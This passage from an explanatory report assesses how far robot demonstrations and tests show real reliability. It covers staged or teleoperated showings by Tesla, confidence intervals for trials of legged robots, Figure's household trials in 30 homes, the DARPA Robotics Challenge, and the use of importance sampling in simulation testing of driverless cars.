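Someone has to put everything back between takes, and these resets can make a task easier if, for example, a sock always starts in the same place, crumpled the same way. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) judge that many demonstrations seem to depend on heavy resets, controlled settings and a narrow range of objects. They noticed that Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained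 on that lock. In a furniture-assembly demonstration from Berkeley, a person drove all the screws, and the last plank had special handles for the robot to grip.

Speeding up a video hides how slow the robot is and makes its hesitations harder to notice. Rivière and Denain found bedroom-tidying videos played at up to ten times normal speed. SkildAI varied the playback speed within a video of a robot putting earphones in their case, so Rivière and Denain could only estimate that the robot was at least three times slower than a person. In the second round, Holson kept his ban on cuts but dropped his ban on sped-up video, joking that it was impossible to get robot companies to comply.

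A live demonstration rules out cuts and retakes, but the audience may not be able to tell who is controlling the robot. In October 2024, Optimus humanoids served drinks, posed for photos and played rock, paper, scissors with guests at Tesla's Cybercab launch. Elon Musk told the crowd that Optimus was "not a canned video". *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that people were apparently controlling some of the robots remotely, which Tesla had not advertised. At least one robot told a guest that a human was assisting it. Xataka On's *We thought we were seeing the future at Tesla's presentation* cites a Bloomberg report that Tesla used people to control some of the robots' capabilities remotely.

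In teleoperation, a person controls the robot directly from a distance. A teleoperated robot that pours a drink shows that its arms, hands and balance are good enough for the job when a person supplies the perception and judgment. It provides almost no evidence about the software that would have to replace that person.

At a Tesla showing in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus robot knocked over some water bottles, raised both hands toward its head and fell backward. Some viewers thought the movement looked like a remote operator taking off a virtual-reality headset, but the cause remains unknown. Musk has said that software alone controlled Optimus in other appearances, including a kung fu display at a film premiere. Viewers cannot tell from the footage of these appearances whether software or a remote operator was controlling the robot.

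Sworn testimony later revealed what the editing had left out of Tesla's best-known driving video. In October 2016, the company released a nearly four-minute film in which a Model X drove through side streets, along a highway and into a parking space. In the opening text, Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Fortune (2023) notes that the man in the film never took the wheel, and Musk wrote on Twitter that the car drove with "no human input at all".

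Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described how the video was filmed in a July 2022 deposition for a lawsuit over a fatal crash. KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, which carries Reuters' account of the transcript, reports that the car followed a predetermined route from Menlo Park to Palo Alto that Tesla had mapped in 3D. Drivers took control during test runs, and a test car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot while the team was trying to show the car parking with nobody in it. When asked whether the video showed the performance of the system customers could buy at the time, Elluswamy answered, "It does not." He said the aim was to portray "what was possible to build into the system".

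On that account, the film showed only that a specially prepared car could complete one mapped route. Customers could not learn from it how often a Tesla would stop at a red light on an unfamiliar road, which Reuters reports the production system could not do at all. Tesla also left out the takeovers during the test runs, which were early evidence of how reliable the system was.

### Grading demonstrations

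Rivière and Denain evaluated published robot demonstrations and deployments. They picked 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation, and looked at the best robot of any shape for each. They considered how reliably it worked, how fast it was compared with a person, what it cost, and whether it could apply its skill to new objects and places. They then gave each task one of five grades.

Two tasks, cooking simple meals and assembling IKEA furniture, were at the "early research stage". Five, including cleaning a kitchen and using keys, had "significant limits in lab", and three were "validated in lab". Two were in pilot deployment and two in production. Of the 11 tasks that mainly involve handling objects, only warehouse picking had reached production.

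Some of the demonstrations they examined look quite different once speed and transfer stand beside the success rate:

| Demonstration | Reported success | Speed compared with a person | Transfer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure, sorting packages for an hour | 95 percent | About four times slower | None |
| DYNA Robotics, folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4 percent | About 60 percent as fast | In other demonstrations, new rooms and garments |
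| Physical Intelligence, jeans and other harder laundry | 75 percent | At least ten times slower for jeans | A newer model folded 50 new items in a new home |
| ByteDance, threading shoelaces | 83 percent | About five times slower | None |
| Google DeepMind, lacing shoes | 70 percent on an easy version, 40 percent on a messy one | About four times slower | None |

Figure published its humanoid's hour-long run without cuts. The robot turned packages so that their barcodes were visible, and handled soft plastic ones more gently than boxes. Because the video showed every mistake, viewers could check the claimed 95 percent.

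Figure could have filmed several hours and published the best one, but that would not have raised the percentage much. For example, a robot that handled 600 packages an hour with a true success rate of 90 percent would reach 95 percent in fewer than one hour in 10,000, if its errors were independent. Choosing the hour matters far more for rare failures that end a run, such as a fall or a jammed arm. A robot that broke down once an hour on average would still get through 37 percent of hours without a breakdown. Even if Figure filmed only the hour it published, the rule of three supports only a lower bound of 20 minutes on the mean time between breakdowns.

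DYNA's run is stronger on both counts. It folded more than 850 napkins with about five failures, which gives a 95 percent interval for the success rate of roughly 98.6 to 99.8 percent. Nobody intervened in 24 hours, which supports a mean of at least eight hours between interventions. However, the napkins were all much alike, so the success rate is weak evidence of how well the robot would fold a basket of mixed clothes.

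Rivière and Denain graded package sorting "validated in lab" because they knew of no real deployment. They based their higher grades on less direct evidence. They estimated from interviews with roboticists that warehouse picking was more than 99 percent reliable, and inferred a similar figure for underwater vehicles from years of commercial use, although nobody had published one. Continued use suggests that customers are satisfied, but they may accept a machine that fails fairly often if a worker can quickly step in.

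### Acrobatics and handling objects

The most widely watched robot footage comes from the Spring Festival Gala in Beijing in February 2026, where Unitree's humanoids performed spins, jumps and backflips with human dancers. A year earlier, the gala's robots had walked stiffly and waved handkerchiefs. Understanding AI reports that the 2026 routine was not teleoperated, so it shows progress in balance and in motor strength and speed.

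When a large troupe of robots performs live without a mistake, the robots are probably very reliable at that routine on that floor. If each of 20 robots had a 90 percent chance of getting through a routine, all 20 would succeed together only 12 percent of the time.

That reliability does not carry over to most paid work. In a choreographed routine, engineers know every movement beforehand and can rehearse until it works. As the robotics executive Brian Machado told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything." A bag of chips, by contrast, bends and slides when a robot grips it, and each bag does so differently. The robot has to adjust its force as the object moves, so engineers can't perfect a fixed sequence. Work whose outcome depends on such forces is called contact-rich, and it includes most packing, cooking and cleaning.

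Viewers easily overlook this difference. In TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime*, Bill Ray of the research firm Gartner says that people who see a humanoid dance or run subconsciously credit it with other skills, such as climbing and throwing. That would be a fair guess about a person, since someone who can do a backflip can also pick up a can. After a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, Brooks also told Scientific American that people wrongly infer general competence from one performance.

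### Footage that counts for more

The most useful way for a company to make its footage more informative is to announce the number of attempts beforehand and publish them all. If 19 of 20 attempts succeed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate is 75 to 99.9 percent. That interval is wide, but it rules out a success rate of 10 percent, which a single selected clip cannot do.

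The video should show each attempt uncut and at normal speed, from the starting position to the final result, so that viewers can see hesitations, second tries and any help. The company also has to decide in advance which objects and room to use, how much time to allow, and what counts as success. Holson's demand for a counter without ketchup residue is one such success criterion. If the robot is supposed to handle any sock, someone other than its trainers should bring the socks.

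A success video should include a short statement of whether anyone could control or advise the robot during the run, how often they did, and what the team had prepared for that place. Tesla's 2016 film didn't disclose the mapped route or the takeovers during test runs, so viewers lacked the information they needed to judge what it showed.

Outside observers can check what a success video shows, though they may have interests of their own. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes RoboArena, a community-run service where developers submit control software for others to test on real robots. Volunteers compare two programs at a time, and the results are used to rank the programs much as chess players are ranked. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams volunteered as evaluators and then often left their assigned comparisons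 unfinished. If a team abandons the comparisons that are going badly for its own program, its ranking rises because those failures are left out, as they are from a highlight video.

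## Repeated trials and competitions with legged robots

In 2026, three research teams published tests that counted every attempt by robots walking on stairs, gaps and stepping stones, and Figure did the same for a humanoid doing housework. Most of the walking tests had only five or ten attempts per condition, which is enough to find a serious weakness but leaves the success rate very uncertain.

### How robots learn to walk

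Engineers now train most walking controllers by trial and error in a simulator, a method called reinforcement learning. The controller is a small neural network that takes in the robot's joint angles and body motion, often with camera images, and outputs a target position for every joint about 50 times a second. The simulator computes how the robot would move. The training program then awards points for matching the commanded speed, deducts them for stumbling or wasting energy, and adjusts the network toward whatever scored well. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, trained a four-legged robot's controller on 4,096 simulated copies at once. In four and a half hours on one graphics card, the copies walked for the equivalent of about nine months.

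No simulator matches the real world exactly, and Frey and colleagues describe two main ways to reduce the mismatch or its effects. Engineers can measure the real motors and make the simulated ones behave like them. They can also randomly vary the simulated robot and ground, which is called domain randomization, so that the controller learns to handle a range of conditions. Wang and colleagues varied the grip of the feet more than sevenfold, added up to a kilogram to the body and pushed the robot every ten seconds. According to Frey and colleagues, the drawback is that the controller learns an average solution that suits no particular robot or place perfectly.

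The controller has never practiced on ground outside the simulated range. It still outputs joint targets there, but training never corrected them. Even a manufacturer's figure can be misleading. Unitree lists a maximum joint torque of 45 newton-meters for the Go2, the four-legged robot that Wang and colleagues used. With that limit in the simulator, fast maneuvers transferred badly to the real robot, and lowering it to 30 newton-meters helped a great deal.

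Companies use the same method. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a whole-body controller trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion and with reinforcement learning in simulation. The controller replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

### Falls at the edges of steps

A simulated robot can save energy by taking short steps and setting its foot on the nearest edge of a stair or gap. This works because the simulated contact between foot and edge is simple. On a real staircase, a foot that hangs half over the edge may slip, leaving the robot in a position it has not practiced recovering from. In *Hiking in the Wild*, Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) photographed their Unitree G1 humanoid stepping on a stair edge, slipping and falling.

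Their remedy is a penalty during training. They spread points through each simulated foot and deduct from the score when any point enters a zone around a sharp edge, deducting more if the foot is moving fast. To test the penalty, they trained one controller with it and one without, and tried each ten times on three real obstacles. A trial succeeded if the robot reached the end and came to a steady stop.

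| Obstacle | Edge penalty | Simulated success | Share of foot supported, in simulation | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | With | 100% | 77% | 10 of 10 |
| Stairs up | Without | 100% | 68% | 8 of 10 |
| Stairs down | With | 99.95% | 67% | 10 of 10 |
| Stairs down | Without | 99.82% | 50% | 6 of 10 |
| Deep gap | With | 100% | 84% | 8 of 10 |
| Deep gap | Without | 99.94% | 21% | 3 of 10 |

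At the deep gap, the controller without the penalty failed six times in 10,000 in simulation and seven times in ten in reality. Ten trials are few, but three successes in ten rule out a true success rate above about 65 percent, so bad luck cannot explain the difference. The simulation did show a warning sign, since only 21 percent of the foot had ground under it on average, but the robot still rarely failed under the simulated physics.

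Ten trials per obstacle were also enough to compare the two controllers. Across the three obstacles, the robot succeeded in 28 of 30 trials with the penalty and 17 of 30 without it. If the penalty made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in only about one in 500 such experiments. Small tests are much better for showing that one controller beats another than for estimating either one's success rate.

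In another test by Zhu and colleagues, the robot walked for four minutes over several staircases and stretches of flat floor without falling or being helped. By the rule of three, that supports only a mean time between falls of at least about 80 seconds. A person steered the robot by remote control in the hardware tests, and the team used separate controllers for stairs, platforms and running. The robot had to stop and stand before each change of controller. The results therefore measure only walking, and a robot that had to choose its own route and controller could fail in more ways.

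### Ten runs over a long course

Zhang, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *RPL*, tested another G1 on a 50-meter course with a 20-degree slope, stairs with treads 22 and 25 centimeters deep, and square stepping stones 25 centimeters wide with 60-centimeter gaps between them. The G1's foot is 21 centimeters long, so a perfectly centered foot on a stone has 2 centimeters to spare at the toe and at the heel. The robot walked back and forth, both forward and backward, for about 200 meters in about two minutes. A single misstep ended the run.

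The robot completed 6 of 10 runs. In simulation, the same controller had completed all 20 runs, on a steeper slope and with a heavier load. The robot's true success rate could be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent, based on the exact binomial interval. If missteps come at a constant rate per meter, the best estimate is about one every 390 meters, but the data are consistent with anything from 150 to 1,500 meters.

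Zhang and colleagues attribute three of the four failed runs to poor foot placement. The robot twice stepped too near the rim of a stepping stone and once too near the side edge of the staircase. Their training already penalized steps near edges, but the robot still stepped close enough to them that a little sensor noise or drift could cause a failure. In half the runs the robot carried 2 kilograms on a simple hook, and the fourth failure occurred when this weight swung and shifted the robot's center of mass further than it had trained for. The team suggests a stricter edge penalty and a gripper that holds the load still.

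If a stricter penalty prevented all three edge failures, the robot would have completed nine runs out of ten. The experiment gives much weaker evidence about the effect of the load. The robot completed three of five runs with the load and three of five without it, but each result fits a true completion rate anywhere from 15 to 95 percent, so a load that doubled the failure rate could easily have gone unnoticed.

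### When the camera misleads the robot

A robot may misperceive even ordinary ground. Wang and colleagues' Go2 robot has a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. One part of its network estimates whether the camera image is reliable. If it isn't, the network ignores the image and the robot walks using only its joint and motion sensors. The network learned to do this in simulation, where it trained with blocked images, large rectangular blotches and random noise.

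The team then disturbed the real camera in six ways. They covered it, shone a flashlight into it, waved a mirror in front of it, and digitally blurred, blanked or added noise to its images. On both flat ground and stairs, they tried each disturbance five times with the robot standing still, five times at half a meter per second and five times at one meter per second. Of the 180 trials, 173 succeeded, or 96 percent.

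The average obscures the fact that all seven failures came in the 60 trials in which the robot was moving on stairs. It never failed in the other 120 trials, when it was on flat ground or standing still on the stairs. Five of the failures came in the ten trials with motion blur, where it succeeded in three of five trials at the slower speed and two of five at the faster one. Wang and colleagues discuss only these five failures, but their full results also include one with the flashlight and one with the mirror. The same robot would have had a higher average in a test with more trials on flat ground.

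The blur may have been harder to detect than the other disturbances. Wang and colleagues produced it by blending each depth image with earlier ones, so the robot still saw a believable staircase that was slightly out of date. The training disturbances also didn't include blur. The robot could handle bad images in general, but it was better at recognizing the kinds it had trained on. In simulation, its detector missed about 3 percent of corrupted moments of those kinds, but 24 percent for two new kinds, stripes and patches that looked like reflections.

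These are the 95 percent intervals for some of the walking results, assuming independent trials:

| Test | Successes | Interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, whole course | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Zhu and colleagues, stairs down with edge penalty | 10 of 10 | 69–100% |
| Zhu and colleagues, deep gap with edge penalty | 8 of 10 | 44–97% |
| Zhu and colleagues, deep gap without it | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
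| Wang and colleagues, blur on stairs, slower | 3 of 5 | 15–95% |
| Wang and colleagues, blur on stairs, faster | 2 of 5 | 5–85% |

None of the results in the table comes close to supporting a claim of 99 percent reliability. That would take 300 runs without a failure, which on Zhang and colleagues' course would mean ten hours of walking, plus time for resets and recharging. A laboratory could do this in a week or two, but probably not for every version of a controller it wants to compare.

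### Housework in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure's trials in September 2026 were much larger. According to its chief executive, Adcock (2026), the company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. It sent in its humanoid robot, controlled by a neural network called Helix 2.5, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that the robot completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent.

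Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure set the rules before the trials began and gave no credit for partly finished work. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, taking at most a minute for each. It had three minutes to fold a towel so that the four corners met to within an inch. To make a bed, it had to get the pillows and both corners of the comforter into the top third of the bed and leave the fabric smooth. If a person stepped in for safety, the trial counted as a failure.

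Figure also kept the homes and objects out of the training data. It set aside the toys, towels and bedding beforehand, and an AI model and then human reviewers checked that none of them appeared in the data used to teach the chores. One fixed version of the network did each chore in all 30 homes. Figure's label for the test, "zero-shot", applies only to the homes and objects. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* points out that the robot had learned all three chores in other places.

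If the robot fully tidied living rooms at its overall success rate of 56 percent, and its success with each toy was independent of the others, it would put about 96 percent of the toys in the basket. The whole-task rate is closer to what matters to the owner, because someone has to finish the job when the robot doesn't.

If all 420 trials were independent, the interval for the true success rate would be 52 to 61 percent. They probably weren't, because an awkward bed or a narrow hallway affects every trial in the same home. With 14 trials per home and a correlation of 0.1 between trials in the same home, the interval would widen to about 49 to 64 percent, which is still far narrower than any interval from the walking tests.

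Adcock and a colleague stressed that the robot succeeded at least once in every home. With 14 trials per home, this was not hard to achieve. A robot that succeeded only 30 percent of the time in every home would have about an 80 percent chance of succeeding at least once in all 30. The result does suggest that no home was impossible for the robot, which an average alone could not show.

The experiment also measured the value of Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. Figure trained a second network on the same chores, with the same design and settings but without Index. It completed 9 percent of trials in blind evaluations. Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* gives 8.3 percent, but both numbers are far below the first network's 56 percent. The videos clearly helped, but the second network was a weak baseline because it started from random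 weights. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a network already trained on images and text, and a comparison with that kind of network would have better shown how much the videos add.

Helix 02 needed training data from the place where it would work. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5, with half as much data about the chores, matched the success rate Helix 02 had at a single familiar site. This is progress in handling new places, but it also implies that Helix 02 failed nearly half the time in a place where it had practiced.

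All of these numbers come from Figure, and nobody outside the company has peer-reviewed them, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes. Adcock released four hours of footage from the homes, an average of 34 seconds for each of the 420 trials. Picking up a roomful of toys takes much longer than that, so at normal speed the footage can cover only part of the test. The success rate also doesn't show how many of the failures were falls.

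Rented homes may be easier than lived-in ones. 爱范儿 mentions building bricks on the carpet, charging cables in sofa gaps and piles of toys that block a path, and regrets that there were only three chores. The robot failed 44 percent of trials even though it could correct itself and try again within the time limits. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

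### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

In a competition, the organizer sets the course and the starting time, so a team cannot wait until its robot is working well or hide a failed run. The best-known example for humanoids is the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which the US military's research agency set up after the Fukushima nuclear accident to encourage the development of robots for disaster work.

Twenty-three teams took part in the finals in Pomona, California, in June 2015. Each robot had an hour to do eight tasks: drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble or clear a way through it, and climb stairs. People controlled or supervised the robots remotely over a connection that DARPA deliberately made unreliable. The robots had no safety ropes, and a team that had to rescue its robot by hand lost at least ten minutes.

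Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. The winner, from the Korean institute KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds with a robot that could kneel and roll on wheels, which let it avoid much of the walking. Many of the robots that relied on two legs fell while getting out of the vehicle, at the door, on the rubble or on the stairs.

Each team had two runs, and only the better one counted. That rule favors a robot that sometimes does very well over one that performs consistently. A robot with a 50 percent chance of completing the course on each run would have a 75 percent chance of completing it at least once in two runs. The team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University did 14 of the 16 tasks over its two runs, without a fall or a rescue by hand, and came seventh.

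Christopher Atkeson, a leader of that team, and his colleagues later studied the failures across the competition. They found that operator errors had caused many of them, so better balance alone would not have prevented those failures. A fall in the finals is therefore evidence about the robot, its operators and the software between them. A robot without operators would fail at a different rate, though not necessarily a lower one. Atkeson and his colleagues also called on researchers to present consistent results instead of videos of rare successes.

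Most people know the event from compilations of robots falling over. The finals allowed for up to 46 runs of up to an hour each, and a short compilation needs only a few seconds from each fall, so it can leave out most of the event. It can still show engineers how the robots fell.

### Half-marathons and robot games

Long races show robots walking or running continuously in public for hours, which short demonstrations cannot. In April 2025, 21 humanoids started a half-marathon in Beijing, and six finished, according to news reports. The fastest, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours and 40 minutes, with one fall and three battery changes. Human handlers ran beside the robots, and operators steered many of them.

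One fall in 2 hours and 40 minutes gives a mean time between falls of 2 hours and 40 minutes, but an estimate based on a single event is very imprecise. If falls come at a constant rate, the 95 percent interval runs from about half an hour to more than 100 hours. The 29 percent share of finishers cannot be used as the success rate of any one robot, because it describes a mixed field of robots, most of which ran the course once. Robots also dropped out for different reasons, and a flat battery or an overheated joint is little evidence of how well a robot balances.

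Failure rates are even harder to estimate from sports with opponents. At the first World Humanoid Robot Games, which brought 280 teams from 16 countries to Beijing in August 2025, robots played soccer, boxed and ran races. In soccer and boxing, a robot may fall because another robot ran into it, and how often that happens depends on the other team. The score only compares the robots that played each other that day. To estimate reliability, the organizers would also have to record each robot's playing time, its falls, and whether it got up by itself or people lifted it.

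In April 2026, a humanoid robot beat the human half-marathon record, cutting the winning time for robots from 2 hours and 40 minutes to under an hour within a year. To cover 21 kilometers at that pace, a robot must stay upright for thousands of strides in a row. But the record comes from the fastest robot's best race. A company that wanted to hire the same model for deliveries would need to know how many of its other runs ended early and how many people had to follow it with spare batteries.

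## Simulation and the deliberate search for edge cases

Because of the curse of rarity, a team that waits for dangerous situations to arise spends nearly all its time recording uneventful driving. In a simulator, the team can create those situations as often as it likes without hurting anyone. It can then search for defects or try to estimate how often the machine would fail in normal use. The estimate is much harder because it also depends on how often each dangerous situation occurs in the real world.

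### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a rare failure rate from a test that contains far too many dangerous situations. The testers draw these situations more often than they really occur, then give each failure a weight equal to its real frequency divided by its test frequency. If *P*(*x*) is the real probability of a trip *x*, and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test, the estimate from *n* trips is

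crash rate ≈ (1/*n*) × the sum of *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all trips that end in a crash

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in 100,000, and a driverless car crashes in 2 percent of these cut-ins and at no other time. Its true crash rate is one per 5 million trips, so testers simulating ordinary traffic would need about 500 million trips to see 100 crashes. If they instead make a sharp cut-in happen on every second trip, 10,000 trips will include 5,000 cut-ins and about 100 crashes. To correct for the extra cut-ins, they give each crash a weight of 1/100,000 divided by 1/2, or 1/50,000. The weighted total is 0.002 crashes in 10,000 trips, which is again one per 5 million.

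That estimate depends on an accurate figure for how often drivers cut in. If they do so on one trip in 20,000, the true crash rate is one per million trips, five times the estimate. Simulating more trips would reduce the random error, which is already only about 20 percent either way with 100 crashes, but it would not reveal this mistake.

A hazard missing from the simulator causes a similar error. Suppose that on one trip in a million a ladder is lying in the lane, and the car hits it half the time. Even if the cut-in figure is right, the true crash rate is 3.5 times the estimate, and no amount of testing without ladders will reveal the error.

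Importance sampling speeds up the test only for the dangers that the testers chose to make more frequent. In the example, a crash on a trip without a cut-in would have a weight of about 2, the same as 100,000 cut-in crashes combined. If all 5,000 trips without a cut-in end safely, the testers can use the rule of three only to put an upper limit of about one in 1,700 on the crash rate for such trips.

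### Making simulated traffic dangerous

In real traffic, a crash may result from several choices by several drivers over a few seconds, so testers cannot just make one event more frequent. Feng and colleagues (2023), in the *Nature* paper *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the simulated vehicles around the tested car to choose which risky move to make and when. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and provides no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues removed those moments from the training data and joined the remaining critical ones together.

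The researchers then drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks while a computer added simulated traffic around it. They claim their method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic. The hypothetical cut-in test is 50,000 times faster simply because sharp cut-ins are so rare. The speed-up measures how much driving the testers save, not whether their simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

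Liu and colleagues built on this work in an assessment published in October 2026. At each critical moment, their simulator selects the vehicle that poses the greatest threat and makes its dangerous moves more likely, while the others drive naturally. It rates each move by multiplying the probability that a human driver would make it by the probability that it would cause a crash. The weight of a crash is the product of the ratios of natural to test probability at every step, so errors in those ratios also multiply. If the traffic model overstates the natural probability of each of five moves by 20 percent, the weight is about 2.5 times what it should be.

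To make crashes happen at realistic rates, the team gave each simulated human driver a small chance of temporarily overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. They adjusted the chances of different human errors until the mix of simulated crashes matched real records. These drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan data. The team had tuned the error rates to crash data, so this agreement is less impressive than it looks. Predicting crashes in a city whose records they had not used would be a harder test.

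Deciding which moves are dangerous is also difficult. The testers treat the car as a black box, so they use a model of human driving to predict when it might crash. But a driverless car may fail where a person would not. The method includes some protection against errors in this prediction, although the simulator will not deliberately repeat a situation that the model rates as harmless.

### Testing an open-source driving system

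Liu and colleagues applied their assessment to Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software that many researchers use. They tested it as a Level 4 system for city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and good weather. The first part of the assessment resembles a human driving test and covers 14 competencies, such as responding to a car that cuts in or turning left across traffic. The types of crash related to these competencies made up 63.3 percent of reported crashes in Washtenaw County, Michigan, in 2021.

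The team sorted possible cases by risk. For cut-ins, they took 11,701 real examples from recorded driving and compared how hard the tested car would have to brake with how hard people had braked. A medium-risk case required harder braking than at least 90 percent of the human examples, and a high-risk case harder than 99 percent. They left out trivial cases and those where a collision was unavoidable, and sampled high-risk cases most densely.

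The team tested Autoware.Universe on 783 cases across 14 competencies and ran each case three times. A collision in any run meant the case failed, and one failed case meant the whole competency failed. Autoware.Universe passed six of the 14 competencies.

| Competency | Cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Person crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle entering the lane | 51 | 71% |
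| Another vehicle turning left | 99 | 56% |
| Another vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Making a right turn | 37 | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Another vehicle turning right | 72 | 3% |
| Making an unprotected left turn | 91 | 3% |
| The six competencies passed | 286 | 0% |

These percentages don't measure crash rates on real roads, because the team chose difficult cases and did not weight them by how often they occur. Some of the six passes also involved poor driving. In 81 percent of cases, Autoware.Universe overreacted to a cut-in, and braking harder than other drivers expect can lead to a rear-end collision.

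A pass also relies on Liu and colleagues' assumption that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones that nobody ran. They count fewer cases as similar when the risk is high. The assumption can still be wrong, because software may fail only at one particular combination of positions. The second part of the assessment found an example.

The software drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test town, in traffic made more dangerous by importance sampling. Liu and colleagues estimated the software's crash rate at 3.01 per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The simulator gave the software the exact positions of everything around it, so the estimate leaves out any crashes caused by poor perception.

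Software this unsafe is not a demanding test of importance sampling, because ordinary simulated traffic would have produced the 96 crashes needed for 20 percent precision in about 32,000 miles. A car as safe as a human driver would need about 32 million miles, so the method would save the most simulated driving for such cars.

The laps also exposed specific defects. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, the software planned a new path and then got stuck. This happened only at particular relative positions of the two vehicles, so a few hand-picked test cases could easily have missed it. The developers fixed the fault after the team reported it. In another case, the software stopped in an intersection during its green light because it predicted that a crossing car would run a red light. Its prediction module did not account for traffic lights, a limitation already listed in the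 manual.

The physical tests were much smaller. A Tesla Model 3 using Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance software, was tested with a dummy car and a dummy child on moving platforms, and passed all ten cases. Even if we treat the cases as a random sample, ten passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 percent. A Lincoln running Autoware.Universe also drove laps among virtual vehicles and had crashes similar to those in the full simulation. In one, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but still hit it.

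### Crashes that nobody could avoid

The Lincoln had the right of way, though Liu and colleagues think it could have avoided the crash by acting earlier. Whether a crash was avoidable matters because a program that searches for collisions can succeed by creating ones that no driver could avoid. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tested software with a United Nations regulation's model of a careful and competent driver. It attributes a collision to the software only if the model driver would have avoided it.

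By this standard, the tested software was responsible for 88.7 percent of the collisions generated by Xiao and colleagues' program, about twice the share for the best rival program. The figure fell to 79.7 percent with a Japanese model driver and rose to 97.1 percent with a third model. In 73.8 percent of cases, the software should have avoided the collision according to all three models. When Xiao and colleagues used data from German roundabouts, the share under the main model was only 57.5 percent.

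These percentages measure how useful the generated collisions are for finding faults, since engineers gain little from a crash that better driving could not have prevented. An estimate of the overall crash rate should still include unavoidable crashes, because the human benchmark includes them.

### Collecting rare scenes

A search in a simulator can only combine the roads, objects and behavior already in the simulator. Dashcam videos can supply new ones. To make the roadwork scenes introduced earlier, Ghosh and colleagues had to recover distances from single-camera videos. They matched the footage to nearby Google Street View images, whose positions are known, to work out the scale and location of each scene. Software then detected vehicles, cones and barrels and placed them in three dimensions.

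The researchers rebuilt 4,244 scenes. Because these were too many to check by hand, they kept only the 2,201 in which the human driver's path scored well. None of the drivers had caused an incident, so a low score probably meant an error in the rebuilt scene or the map. However, the scoring system also deducts points for hard braking and near misses, so the filter may have removed some of the most useful edge cases.

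The team used the remaining scenes to find out why planners struggle with roadworks. When they removed all moving traffic, the best planner's score rose only from 57.5 to 62.2, so most of the difficulty came from the layout. Planners often stayed in the mapped lane when the cones directed traffic out of it. Ghosh and colleagues say it is still an open question whether scores in their simulator predict results on the road. Their videos also cover only daytime driving in good weather.

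Companies' own driving logs are another source of edge cases. For *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each from cars operated by Motional, a robotaxi developer. A Google AI model rated the difficulty of the front-camera video from 1 to 10. Human experts then reviewed the clips rated 5 or higher and confirmed about 82 percent of them as long-tail situations. That figure doesn't measure how many edge cases the model missed among the clips it rated lower.

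The selection rule left another gap because it counted an unusual event only if the event changed how the car drove, for example by making it brake. The rule could therefore exclude a hazard that the car should have reacted to but ignored, even though such a case would be especially useful for finding defects.

Huang and colleagues used the clips to compare planners, which each proposed a path for the next five seconds. A planner trained on another driving dataset scored 52.6 out of 100, while one of the same design trained on the new clips scored 65.0. Adding written explanations of the scenes and decisions to the training raised the score to 73.1. Part of the gap between the first two scores may come from differences between the datasets, such as the sensors on the cars. The other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the planner proposed, so the test could not show whether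 a planner would recover from a mistake. Huang and colleagues caution that their clips, from four US cities, do not represent everyday driving. The share of clips that show roadworks, for instance, cannot be used as the real frequency of roadworks in importance sampling.

Testers can also use language models to invent scenes. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop. One language model writes a scene, a second one criticizes it, and a simulator then runs the revised version. If the scene is an edge case, the system creates similar ones. Otherwise, it tries something new. The system might produce combinations that no engineer had considered, but its output is not evidence of how often those scenes occur.

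### Simulated tests of legged robots

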